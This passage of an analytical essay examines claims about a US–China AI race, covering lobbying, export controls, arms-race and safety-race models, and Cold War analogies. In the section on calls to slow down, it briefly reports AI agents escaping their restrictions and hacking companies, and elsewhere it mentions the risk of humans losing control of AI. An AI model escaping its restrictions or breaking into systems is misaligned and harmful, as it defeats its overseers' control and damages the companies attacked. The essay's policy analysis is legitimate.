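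Ding concedes that this has "some validity", because Chinese rules may require companies to report software weaknesses to the government. He notes that it's unclear which companies and weaknesses the rules cover, and he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Firefox's developers, for example, used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The damage might therefore be limited, but having such a model months before a rival does would still be an advantage, since a defender can't use a model that the attacker has kept secret.

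Ding disagrees more sharply about speed. Anthropic expects that a government could field new military capabilities, such as autonomous targeting, "in weeks, not years". Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that armies and economies need decades to absorb them. Armed forces took that long to make full use of electricity, which helped them most in communications, transport and logistics. He also finds that Chinese businesses adopt technology slowly. They use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies.

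Anthropic is more convincing about software than about weapons. A hacker can use a better model on the day it becomes available, while an army has to build drones, train crews and change its tactics. Electricity is therefore a fairly good guide to military uses of AI but a poor one to hacking. Ding also gives little weight to the possibility that AI will soon speed up AI research, as one of his readers complained. If it does, even a lead of a few months could become permanent, giving its holder what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024. It depends on a forecast about AI, though, and doesn't show that the Chinese government shares that forecast.

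In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic imagines two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip restrictions and stopped the copying of American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second scenario, Washington has done neither, and Chinese labs are almost level with American ones, Chinese companies and agencies adopt AI faster than their American counterparts, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap systems around the world.

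Anthropic introduces the second future by warning that Chinese firms could end up "even overtaking America". But in its detailed description of that future, Chinese models are still a few months behind and slightly less capable, so the introduction is more alarming than the scenario itself. Anthropic and others reported roughly the same gap in 2026, so in model quality, the future Anthropic wants to prevent looks much like the present. It would be more dangerous mainly because AI itself would, as Anthropic expects, be far more powerful by then.

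## Are AI race claims testable, and whom do they serve?

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 have a date and a measure, so readers can compare them with what happens. Most other claims about the AI race have neither. American officials and executives often say that the United States must win, but they don't agree on what it would be winning.

### No agreed finish line

Aschenbrenner and some Biden administration officials saw AGI as the prize because they thought the first country to build it could permanently dominate the others. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, cared more about exports. According to Transformer, he said winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, expects computing power to decide the contest. Pete Hegseth has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Kyle Chan, a China specialist at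 Brookings, told Congress that the country that best turned AI into broad economic and social gains would win, as Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

The White House combined several of these prizes in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which compared the AI race to the space race. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson object that the space race had an obvious end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none. They also think a lead in AI can't last because the knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, for example, but the model's release showed DeepSeek and other competitors that the approach worked. The only lasting victory, in their view, would be to use a temporary lead to conquer or disable the rival.

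This objection is good against people who switch between prizes but less effective against Aschenbrenner, because a decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line. Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improving AI would probably run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, so a rival could catch up. They may be right, but this is a forecast about AI, and they admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips have lasted for decades.

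In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025) makes the more ambitious criticism that stories about AGI contain contradictions, and that a contradiction lets people conclude anything. The second claim is logically sound. Suppose P is both true and false. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q. But P is also false, so Q must be true.

Lindsay's examples don't quite fit this rule. He quotes a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who call AI a future "key determinant of order" and also a destabilising force. The two claims are compatible, since nuclear weapons were both. A looser problem remains, because a speaker who can choose among five prizes can always find one that China seems close to winning.

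### When good and bad news support the same policy

DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to sell in China under American export rules. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed the model. A House committee treated DeepSeek's success as a sign that the export controls were leaking, while China's state news agency treated it as proof that they had failed. R1 also seemed to need much less computing power than American companies had assumed, but American officials took it as a reason to build data centres faster. David Sacks concluded from R1 that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI safety.

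Supporters of the controls also cite China's difficulties. Feith attributes much of the weakness of Chinese chips to American and allied policy. At a debate reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who had complained that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. DeepSeek has therefore been used as evidence both that the controls need tightening and that they work.

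Export controls can slow Chinese companies down and still have gaps, but supporters rarely say what result would persuade them that the controls weren't worth having. If a Chinese breakthrough makes it more likely that America needs tighter controls, the absence of a breakthrough has to make it less likely, just as the lack of evidence for a secret Soviet submarine detector had to make its existence less likely.

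### One premise and two chip policies

Officials have cited the race to justify both restricting and permitting chip sales to China, which is the clearest sign of how loose the premise is. The Biden administration restricted sales partly because it feared that China would reach AGI first. The Trump administration also said it was in a race, but it let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resume and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Sacks argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China learning to make its own. Nvidia, which stood to profit, said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

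Phenomenal World (2025) describes this as a move from protecting America's chip advantage to exporting whole American systems. The reversal was incomplete. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) notes that the H200 sales came with conditions and that Washington also limited shipments of chipmaking machinery to factories in China.

People who share a goal can reasonably disagree about how to reach it, but some of the disagreement comes from having different goals. An official who expects AGI within a few years will want to deny China every advanced chip. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who agrees with him may care more about market share.

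The claim that America is in a race doesn't settle which policy is right. The useful question is whether Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips will buy fewer from Huawei, and politicians don't answer it by saying only that America must win.

### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

Several claims about the race are testable, or become so with a little work.

| Claim | What would count against it |
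|---|---|
| Chinese models are only months behind | Independent tests show a delay of more than a year |
| Computing power will decide the contest | A Chinese company with far fewer chips takes the lead and keeps it |
| Selling chips to China keeps it dependent on America | Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips but move most of their work to Huawei's |
| A lead in AI cannot last | One country's lead grows for several years |

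A date alone doesn't make a claim testable, as the forecast of Soviet warheads showed. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". If China is still behind in 2031, OpenAI can say that the party was determined but failed. Testing the warning would require evidence of what Chinese leaders intended.

Claims about regulation are often looser still. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website opposing the bill warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". It gave no date, no measure of the lead and no probability. With invented numbers, a version of this warning about a federal law might be:

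> If Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires safety tests before companies release their most powerful AI models, there is a 15 per cent chance that a Chinese company's model will be the best publicly available one in Epoch AI's tests on 31 December 2029. If Congress passes no such law, the chance is 10 per cent.

The case against the law now depends on a difference of five percentage points, which a senator can weigh against the accidents that testing might prevent. Readers of the original slogan couldn't tell whether the difference was five points or fifty. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because Congress will either pass the law or not. But a lobby group that made such forecasts about many bills would build a record that legislators could check.

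### What the companies wanted

Lobbyists have little reason to be so precise if a vague warning works. *When the chips are down*, an unpublished paper from April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and investors have used the race. Liu, a journalist, set out much of its case in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The paper draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, submissions to the government, contracts, political donations and interviews with China specialists. These sources are good evidence of what companies said and gained, but weaker evidence of whether officials would have acted differently if nobody had mentioned China.

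Their account gives an important role to the National Security Commission on AI, the official body that Schmidt chaired. Its 15 members included Oracle's chief executive, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. In 2021 the commission asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal money for research, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The commission needed people with experience building AI, but several members were advising the government to buy more of what their employers sold.

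The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, far less than a fivefold increase. Palantir and Scale AI, which had pushed for more spending to counter China, won large contracts. Transformer cites up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. These contracts are poor evidence that the companies' warnings won them business. Scale got its contract in 2022, the year before Wang gave Congress his misleading comparison of Chinese and American spending. Palantir's $10 billion is the ceiling of a ten-year Army agreement signed in 2025, which also replaced many older contracts.

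The campaign against SB 1047 is a better example of the AI race being used to lobby. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for the website that warned about China. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that September. It is unclear how much the warning mattered, because Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering how people would use them.

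In 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and invoked it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The government had partly invited this by asking how to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google and Anthropic also wrote about competition in their replies. Still, it is hard to see why China should be a reason for every proposal a company makes.

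The companies and their investors have since put money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own.

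Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, went further. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, a *People's Daily* article relaying a *WIRED* investigation, reports that the group's marketers offered social media influencers about $5,000 for a video warning about Chinese AI and supplied sample wording. *People's Daily* is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and has an obvious interest in the story, but Capelouto also mentions the *WIRED* report in Semafor. Nobody has shown that ONA paid for a conclusion, but this group supplied one and offered people money to repeat it. Its funders may still have believed the message, since people also pay to spread what they believe.

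### Does winning require fewer rules?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Peking University law professor Gilad Abiri gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief behind these campaigns, that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first and asks whether deregulation would improve it. Deregulation would improve security only if a faster country could keep its lead, safety rules slowed companies down a lot, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

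On the first, he cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads in AI can shrink quickly, but it doesn't show that a short lead is worthless, particularly if AI begins to speed up its own development.

His evidence on the second assumption is less direct, because much of the research he uses concerns environmental regulation. He argues, for example, that emissions standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. A rule that rewards a new kind of car may have little in common with one that delays an AI model's release. AI companies and their investors also spend heavily to defeat some rules, so they presumably expect those rules to hurt them.

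Abiri's comparison with China is more persuasive. In 2023 Beijing relaxed its draft rules on generative AI, dropping a general requirement for licences before release. But it kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict controls on content. Chinese companies have come close to the frontier while obeying rules that American lobbyists would call crippling. The relaxation suggests that Beijing also thought some rules were too burdensome, so the comparison doesn't show that regulation has no drawbacks. But it weakens the claim that a requirement to test the largest models would by itself give China the lead.

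On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation would make it easier for criminals and hostile states to use AI for cyberattacks, propaganda and biological weapons. Whether it would depends on which rules a government drops. Ending checks on synthetic DNA orders could help someone make a biological weapon, while faster permits for power lines would not.

Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. That is plausible but separate from his three objections. If those objections are right, deregulation is a mistake even when everyone proposing it is sincere.

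### How far the Cold War comparison holds

Marshall's experts mostly sought each other out because they already agreed, and something similar happened with chip policy. Jason Matheny served on Schmidt's commission, founded CSET and then worked in the Biden White House. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, names him among the officials with overlapping careers who did much of the work on the 2022 controls. Congress also heard from a narrow group. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that most participants came from industry. Their shared beliefs included "AI nationalism", the idea that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI.

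Some of the evidence is secret, as it was in the Cold War. Officials may have intelligence about China that they can't publish, and AI companies know more about their unreleased models than outsiders do. Invoking China can also help justify almost anything, as invoking the Soviet Union did. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found companies and their allies using the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules.

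AI companies have a greater conflict of interest than Marshall's contractors, who didn't build missiles. OpenAI warns about Chinese AI and also sells the American alternative, as if Northrop had estimated Soviet air defences while building the bombers meant to get past them.

Outsiders can check much more than they could in 1976, when Team B's readers could not inspect a Soviet missile. Independent researchers can now download DeepSeek's models and test them. This helps explain why claims about the quality of Chinese models have become more accurate since 2024, while claims about Beijing's intentions have improved less.

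Advocates in the AI race also often want something different from what Cold War advocates wanted. Supporters of the Cold War build-up wanted public money, which Congress had to vote on every year. AI companies often want the government not to regulate them, which costs taxpayers nothing at first and doesn't appear in any budget. If a state drops a safety rule, nobody can point to the accident the rule would have prevented. But this difference is shrinking. The AI Now Institute describes a shift from demands for deregulation to demands for state support, and in 2025 Anthropic asked for help with energy supplies as well as fewer barriers to using AI.

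### Everyone has an interest

People who gain from a claim can still be right about it. The claim that Chinese models are close to American ones has held up well, though it suited companies that wanted contracts or lighter regulation.

Companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wants Washington to block those sales, and each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic's support for chip controls is poor evidence of sincerity because the controls mostly hurt its competitors. Its support for rules that would bind Anthropic itself is better evidence. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026) summarises a *Guardian* report that the company has spent millions of dollars lobbying for stronger regulation.

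Lindsay suspects a selfish motive here too, because safety rules make it harder for new companies to compete. Safety rules do have this effect in some industries, but SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most small companies. Critics who call a company selfish both when it opposes regulation and when it supports it have also made their own claim unfalsifiable.

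The critics have interests as well. Chris Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI regulation, argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that the US and China should make AI safety a shared priority. Some critics also overstate their case. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* says that the China threat seems to be "nothing more than a performative manipulation", and supports this partly with polls showing that Americans dislike AI. Those polls explain why companies might want to cite a foreign threat, but they don't show that the threat is imaginary.

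Several organisations in this dispute have received money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It has funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer says helped shape Biden's policy, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

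The recipients of this money don't all say the same thing, though a reader could suspect that the funding influenced the criticism of the race or the case for chip controls. People from CSET helped design the controls, but CSET also published the low estimate of Chinese government spending on AI. Transformer criticised the policy of people whom its own funder had supported.

### The calls to slow down

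CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a slowdown in September 2026. They would have had little reason to do so if they talked about China only to avoid regulation. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

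Self-interest could still partly explain the calls for a slowdown. They followed incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions and hacked into companies, so executives may have feared being blamed for the next one. A slowdown that bound everyone would also help protect the leading companies. But these explanations are more complicated than the one critics usually offer, that companies invoke China so they can build as fast as they like. The calls make it more likely that some executives sincerely fear what they are building.

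They don't show that the same executives had stopped believing in the race. According to Guancha's summary, Amodei said the United States could slow down only as much as it could without letting China catch up. Trump rejected any slowdown, arguing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The *Guardian* observed that the AI industry had been making the same argument for years.

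## Does talk of a race help to cause one?

If Chinese officials hear often enough that whoever wins AI wins everything, they may decide that they can't afford to lose, even if they had no plan to race before. Yi-Ling Liu warned in Transformer that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling, and Marshall's critics say much the same about the rivalries he studied. The warning is plausible but hard to prove, because two countries can also end up racing without either saying anything false about the other.

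### Prophecies, spirals and failures of deterrence

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. In his main example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it has lent most of that money out. The depositors can then say that the rumour was right. Merton thought wars could start in a similar way, when two governments believe war is inevitable and each answers the other's defensive preparations with more of its own.

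The AI race fits Merton's pattern only if China wasn't racing when Americans first said it was, and then began to race because of what Americans said or did. The evidence for the first condition is reasonable, since nobody has found a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, but the second is much harder to establish.

A security dilemma can start without a false belief. One government buys missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure they are only for defence, so it buys some too, and the first government takes this as proof of hostile aims. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted such spirals of fear with failures of deterrence. In a spiral, both sides mainly want to be safe, and each mistakes the other's fear for aggression. Deterrence fails when one side really does want to expand and thinks the other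 is too weak or too timid to stop it. Scholars often cite the months before the First World War as an example of a spiral and Hitler's expansion in the 1930s as an example of failed deterrence.

The two situations call for opposite policies. Restraint may calm a frightened rival, and threats will frighten it more. An aggressive rival will take restraint for weakness, and threats may be the only thing that stops it. A government that misjudges its rival makes its problem worse. It can't tell which kind of rival it faces from weapons alone, because frightened and aggressive states both buy them. The rival's response to restraint is more informative, but testing it can be dangerous if the rival is aggressive.

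### Richardson's arms race model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. Let x and y be the two countries' levels of arms. Each year they change as follows:

change in x = k × y − a × x + g

change in y = k × x − a × y + g

Here k measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The last term, g, is grievance, the hostility that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

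Suppose k is 0.4 and a is 0.5 on both sides. Arms stop growing when each country has 10g. At that level, each country adds 4g a year in reaction to its rival and g out of grievance, and cuts 5g because of the cost.

Now suppose each country overestimates the other's arms by 10 per cent. Each reacts as if k were 0.44, and arms settle at g / (0.5 − 0.44), or about 16.7g. This raises the real level of arms by two-thirds, because each side buys extra weapons and the other side then exaggerates those too. If both overestimate by 30 per cent, k is in effect 0.52, which is larger than a, so arms grow without limit.

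| Who overestimates | Where arms settle |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 10g each |
| Both, by 10 per cent | about 16.7g each |
| One, by 30 per cent | about 24g for that country, 21g for its rival |
| Both, by 30 per cent | they never settle |

In the third row, a country that judges its rival accurately still ends up with more than twice as many weapons as before, because the other country made a mistake.

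These results are dramatic partly because I chose values of k and a that are close together. If k were 0.2, arms would settle at 3.3g and rise only to 4.2g if both countries overestimated by 30 per cent. Nobody has reliable values for the United States and China. Richardson did fit his equations to European military spending before 1914, but many equations can fit a few years of data.

The model also assumes that governments never plan ahead, negotiate or give up because a rival looks too strong, so it can't represent successful deterrence. It counts an air defence missile the same as a bomber. AI has no obvious unit to replace x and y. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong, so the two sides could easily misjudge each other.

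The equations still show when exaggeration can't cause a race. If the rival doesn't react at all, so that its k is zero, it settles at 2g whatever the other country does. The other country settles at 3.6g if it judges the rival correctly and at about 4.1g if it overestimates the rival by 30 per cent. The overestimate wastes money but doesn't cause the rival to arm further.

### Rivalry and caution

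In an AI race the competitors also choose how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose skill minus s is highest wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

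The teams also feel some degree of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader then chooses

s = d / e

or complete safety if d is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. At 0.2 it disappears.

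Hostile talk could therefore make an AI race more dangerous without making anybody work faster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" describes an enmity close to 1. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both warned Washington about China, used the slogan in a 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks, which Rendall and colleagues quote. The three feared that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

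The same formula gives some support to people who want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. In the model, a bigger lead does make the leader more cautious, but the effort to gain it may also increase enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level stays at 0.25. Rendall and colleagues add that a government with a lead might not use it for safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would.

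Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can rise when teams know more about each other's progress, because teams that know they are nearly level have the most reason to cut corners on safety. Their model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, which many critics of the race narrative deny. But competitors who believe this assumption would behave as the model describes even if it is false, so persuading more people of it could itself be harmful.

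### The German bomb and the Soviet missiles

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. But by the middle of 1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research effort. American investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers they captured in Strasbourg, but the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left it in December, because he had joined only to prevent Hitler from being the sole owner of a bomb.

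The American project hastened a Soviet bomb, but this wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because the Americans had been racing Germany, which dropped out without building one. Stalin had approved a small programme during the war, partly because his spies were reporting on British and American research, and he made it an emergency after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Soviet physicists would probably have built a bomb eventually without the American example, since the basic science was public before the war.

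Race talk did not provoke Moscow either. The American government said nothing in public about its project until it used the bomb, and the absence of fission papers from Western physics journals had alerted Georgy Flyorov. The Manhattan Project shows that one country's weapons programme can speed up another's, and that a race can outlast the reason for starting it, but it provides little evidence about the effect of rhetoric.

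The missile build-up of the 1960s comes closer to what Merton described. Kennedy campaigned on a missile gap that didn't exist, and his administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. In October 1961 his deputy secretary of defense announced that the United States was far ahead. A year later Moscow had to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and a Soviet diplomat reportedly told an American official that the Soviet Union would never let this happen again. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force in the years that followed. Robert McNamara, who had overseen the American build-up as secretary of defense, said in 1967 that the United States had bought more missiles than it needed because it was unsure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

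But Soviet leaders had been waiting for a missile that was practical to deploy in large numbers, and would probably have built many once they had one. Interviews that Marshall's office paid for suggested that they were also under pressure from the defence industry. The Soviet Union kept adding ICBMs for years after the United States stopped in 1967. Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, said in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." That is a little unfair, because the Americans were by then putting several warheads on each missile. Exaggeration can explain only the start of the process, since Wohlstetter found that by the mid-1960s American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low.

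McNamara's "partly" seems right to me. The American build-up and the humiliation over Cuba probably led the Soviet Union to build a larger force sooner, but it would still have built a big one if it had faced only a few hundred American missiles.

Marshall took both sides of this dispute at different times. His earlier view was that internal forces drove Soviet weapons programmes. In The National Interest, Desch asks why Americans should have treated Soviet weapons as evidence of the worst intentions if factories and ministries were producing them for their own reasons. As far as anyone has shown, Marshall never answered this publicly.

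His two positions can be partly reconciled. Internal forces may have decided how much the Soviet Union spent, while American weapons influenced what it bought. The fairly steady defence burden in the CIA's final estimates fits this reading, and Marshall's strategy could still have worked in the case of air defence. But his critics and his defenders would both have to concede that neither American assessments nor American pressure could have changed total Soviet spending very much.

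### What came before the talk

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, made an early version of the argument about AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought describing AI as a race was risky even if nobody acted on it, because it could make governments more suspicious of each other and discourage careful discussion of safety. A real race would add the temptation to cut corners and the danger of conflict, and a victory could leave too much power in too few hands. They wanted leaders to talk about AI as a shared project instead. The warning was sensible but came too early to rest on much evidence about how governments had responded.

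The Chinese plan of July 2017 came before most of the American rhetoric, so it doesn't provide that evidence. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the same year and describes them as a reaction to the plan. American and British achievements are a more likely influence on Beijing. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game from China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player, in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The Obama administration had also published a national strategy for AI research in October 2016.

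The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, so Chinese officials were already using the language of rivalry. The plan then alarmed Americans. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in an article they sponsored in *The Atlantic*. If this was a spiral, it may have started with AlphaGo, a British program that plays the board game Go.

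### Chips before and after the controls

Beijing also wanted to make its own chips before the American restrictions of October 2022. The government set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of about 204 billion in 2019. The 2024 fund was 344 billion yuan. That was an increase of 69 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the previous fund, which is slight evidence of a response to the restrictions. But the United States had already imposed sanctions on two Chinese technology companies, ZTE and Huawei, before the second fund, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the years before American pressure from the years after.

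The controls probably had a greater effect on companies. Until 2022 a Chinese AI developer could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to choose a weaker Chinese one, even if the government wanted it to. The controls gave private companies the same interest in Chinese chips that the state already had. Beijing also retaliated by requiring licences from August 2023 for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

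Washington has since struggled to undo the change. It now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200, but few buyers have come forward. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 there had been "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The conditions attached to the sales may also have deterred buyers. Still, this is early evidence against the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on America, since a company that has lost a supplier once has good reason not to rely on it again.

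Supporters of the controls can accept all this. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind, so the restrictions may have made China both more determined and less capable. Richardson's equations can't represent this because they have no term for one side making arms more expensive for the other.

The episode is also a poor test of whether *talk* causes a race. American officials imposed the controls partly because some of them believed in a race to AGI, but Chinese companies reacted to losing their chips, and would have done so if Washington had given a different reason.

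### Do the words themselves matter?

The most direct evidence on the effect of race talk is a single remark. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

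This is how a spiral would work inside a government. A Chinese official who proposes slowing a model's release has to answer colleagues who can now quote the White House. But the evidence is one person's comment, reported second-hand, and advocates who are losing an argument may blame foreigners too readily. China's public position didn't harden that week. At the same conference, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Beijing may have seen a chance to look more responsible than Washington. If so, the race talk had a different effect from the one critics fear.

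American advocates of cooperation have had similar trouble. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event in Washington with two Chinese scientists. The head of an advocacy group funded by Meta accused American lawmakers of falling for Chinese propaganda. Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

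In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults and showed some of them a message about the dangers of an arms race with China. Those people supported cooperating with China more strongly than they supported spending more on military AI. This suggests that talk of a race doesn't always push people towards one, and that warning about an arms race can encourage cooperation. The respondents were ordinary Americans, however, and nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on Chinese officials.

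Rendall and colleagues make the fullest case that American talk could start a race. They think China isn't clearly racing but "may feel compelled to do so" if the race narrative takes hold. They cite a magazine essay for this, not evidence from Beijing, so it remains a prediction, though a reasonable one. They say more about the possible consequences of a race. The United States could lose, a crisis over Taiwan could become a war, or humans could lose control of the AI that the two countries were hurrying to build.

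Rendall and colleagues recommend a form of reassurance that would require the United States to give up little. During the Cold War, American officials told Moscow about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither country wanted the other to have an accident. They would like governments to share AI safety methods for the same reason. Sharing would be useful even if the diagnosis of a spiral is wrong, as long as the methods don't also make a rival's AI more powerful.

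### A race with or without the rhetoric

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, takes the opposite view of the facts. He thinks two barely controlled races are already under way, one among about five companies and the other between the superpowers. He argues that Beijing has good reason to be afraid, because the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI, Pete Hegseth has announced a strategy to speed up military use of AI, and for at least six months in 2026 the United States would have Anthropic's Mythos model while China had nothing like it. Ferguson compares that advantage to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949.

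Most of his evidence is about what Americans have done, and he infers from it how Chinese leaders must feel. He quotes only one Chinese official on the subject, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who called for more research into the risks of new technologies and special protection for strategic assets. A government might say this out of fear, or only because it wanted to stop industrial espionage.

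Ferguson identifies one way exaggeration could do harm. He thinks newspaper reports "almost certainly exaggerate" how much AI contributed to the American bombing of Iran in 2026, but also almost certainly frightened America's adversaries. He worries that China might try to gain control of Taiwan's chip factories before it fell too far behind, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. A country that believes it is losing may try to stop the race instead of speeding up its own research.

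Ferguson thinks the race is real, but he wants the two countries to end it through arms control. Whether China is racing is therefore a separate question from whether America should race, even if many politicians treat a yes to the first as a yes to the second.

The race among AI companies doesn't depend on China. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that if somebody was going to build powerful AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and they founded OpenAI with others that year. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for its search business. Altman's reasoning closely resembles the argument that a country should build powerful AI before its rival does, and it too may have helped create the competition it was meant to manage.

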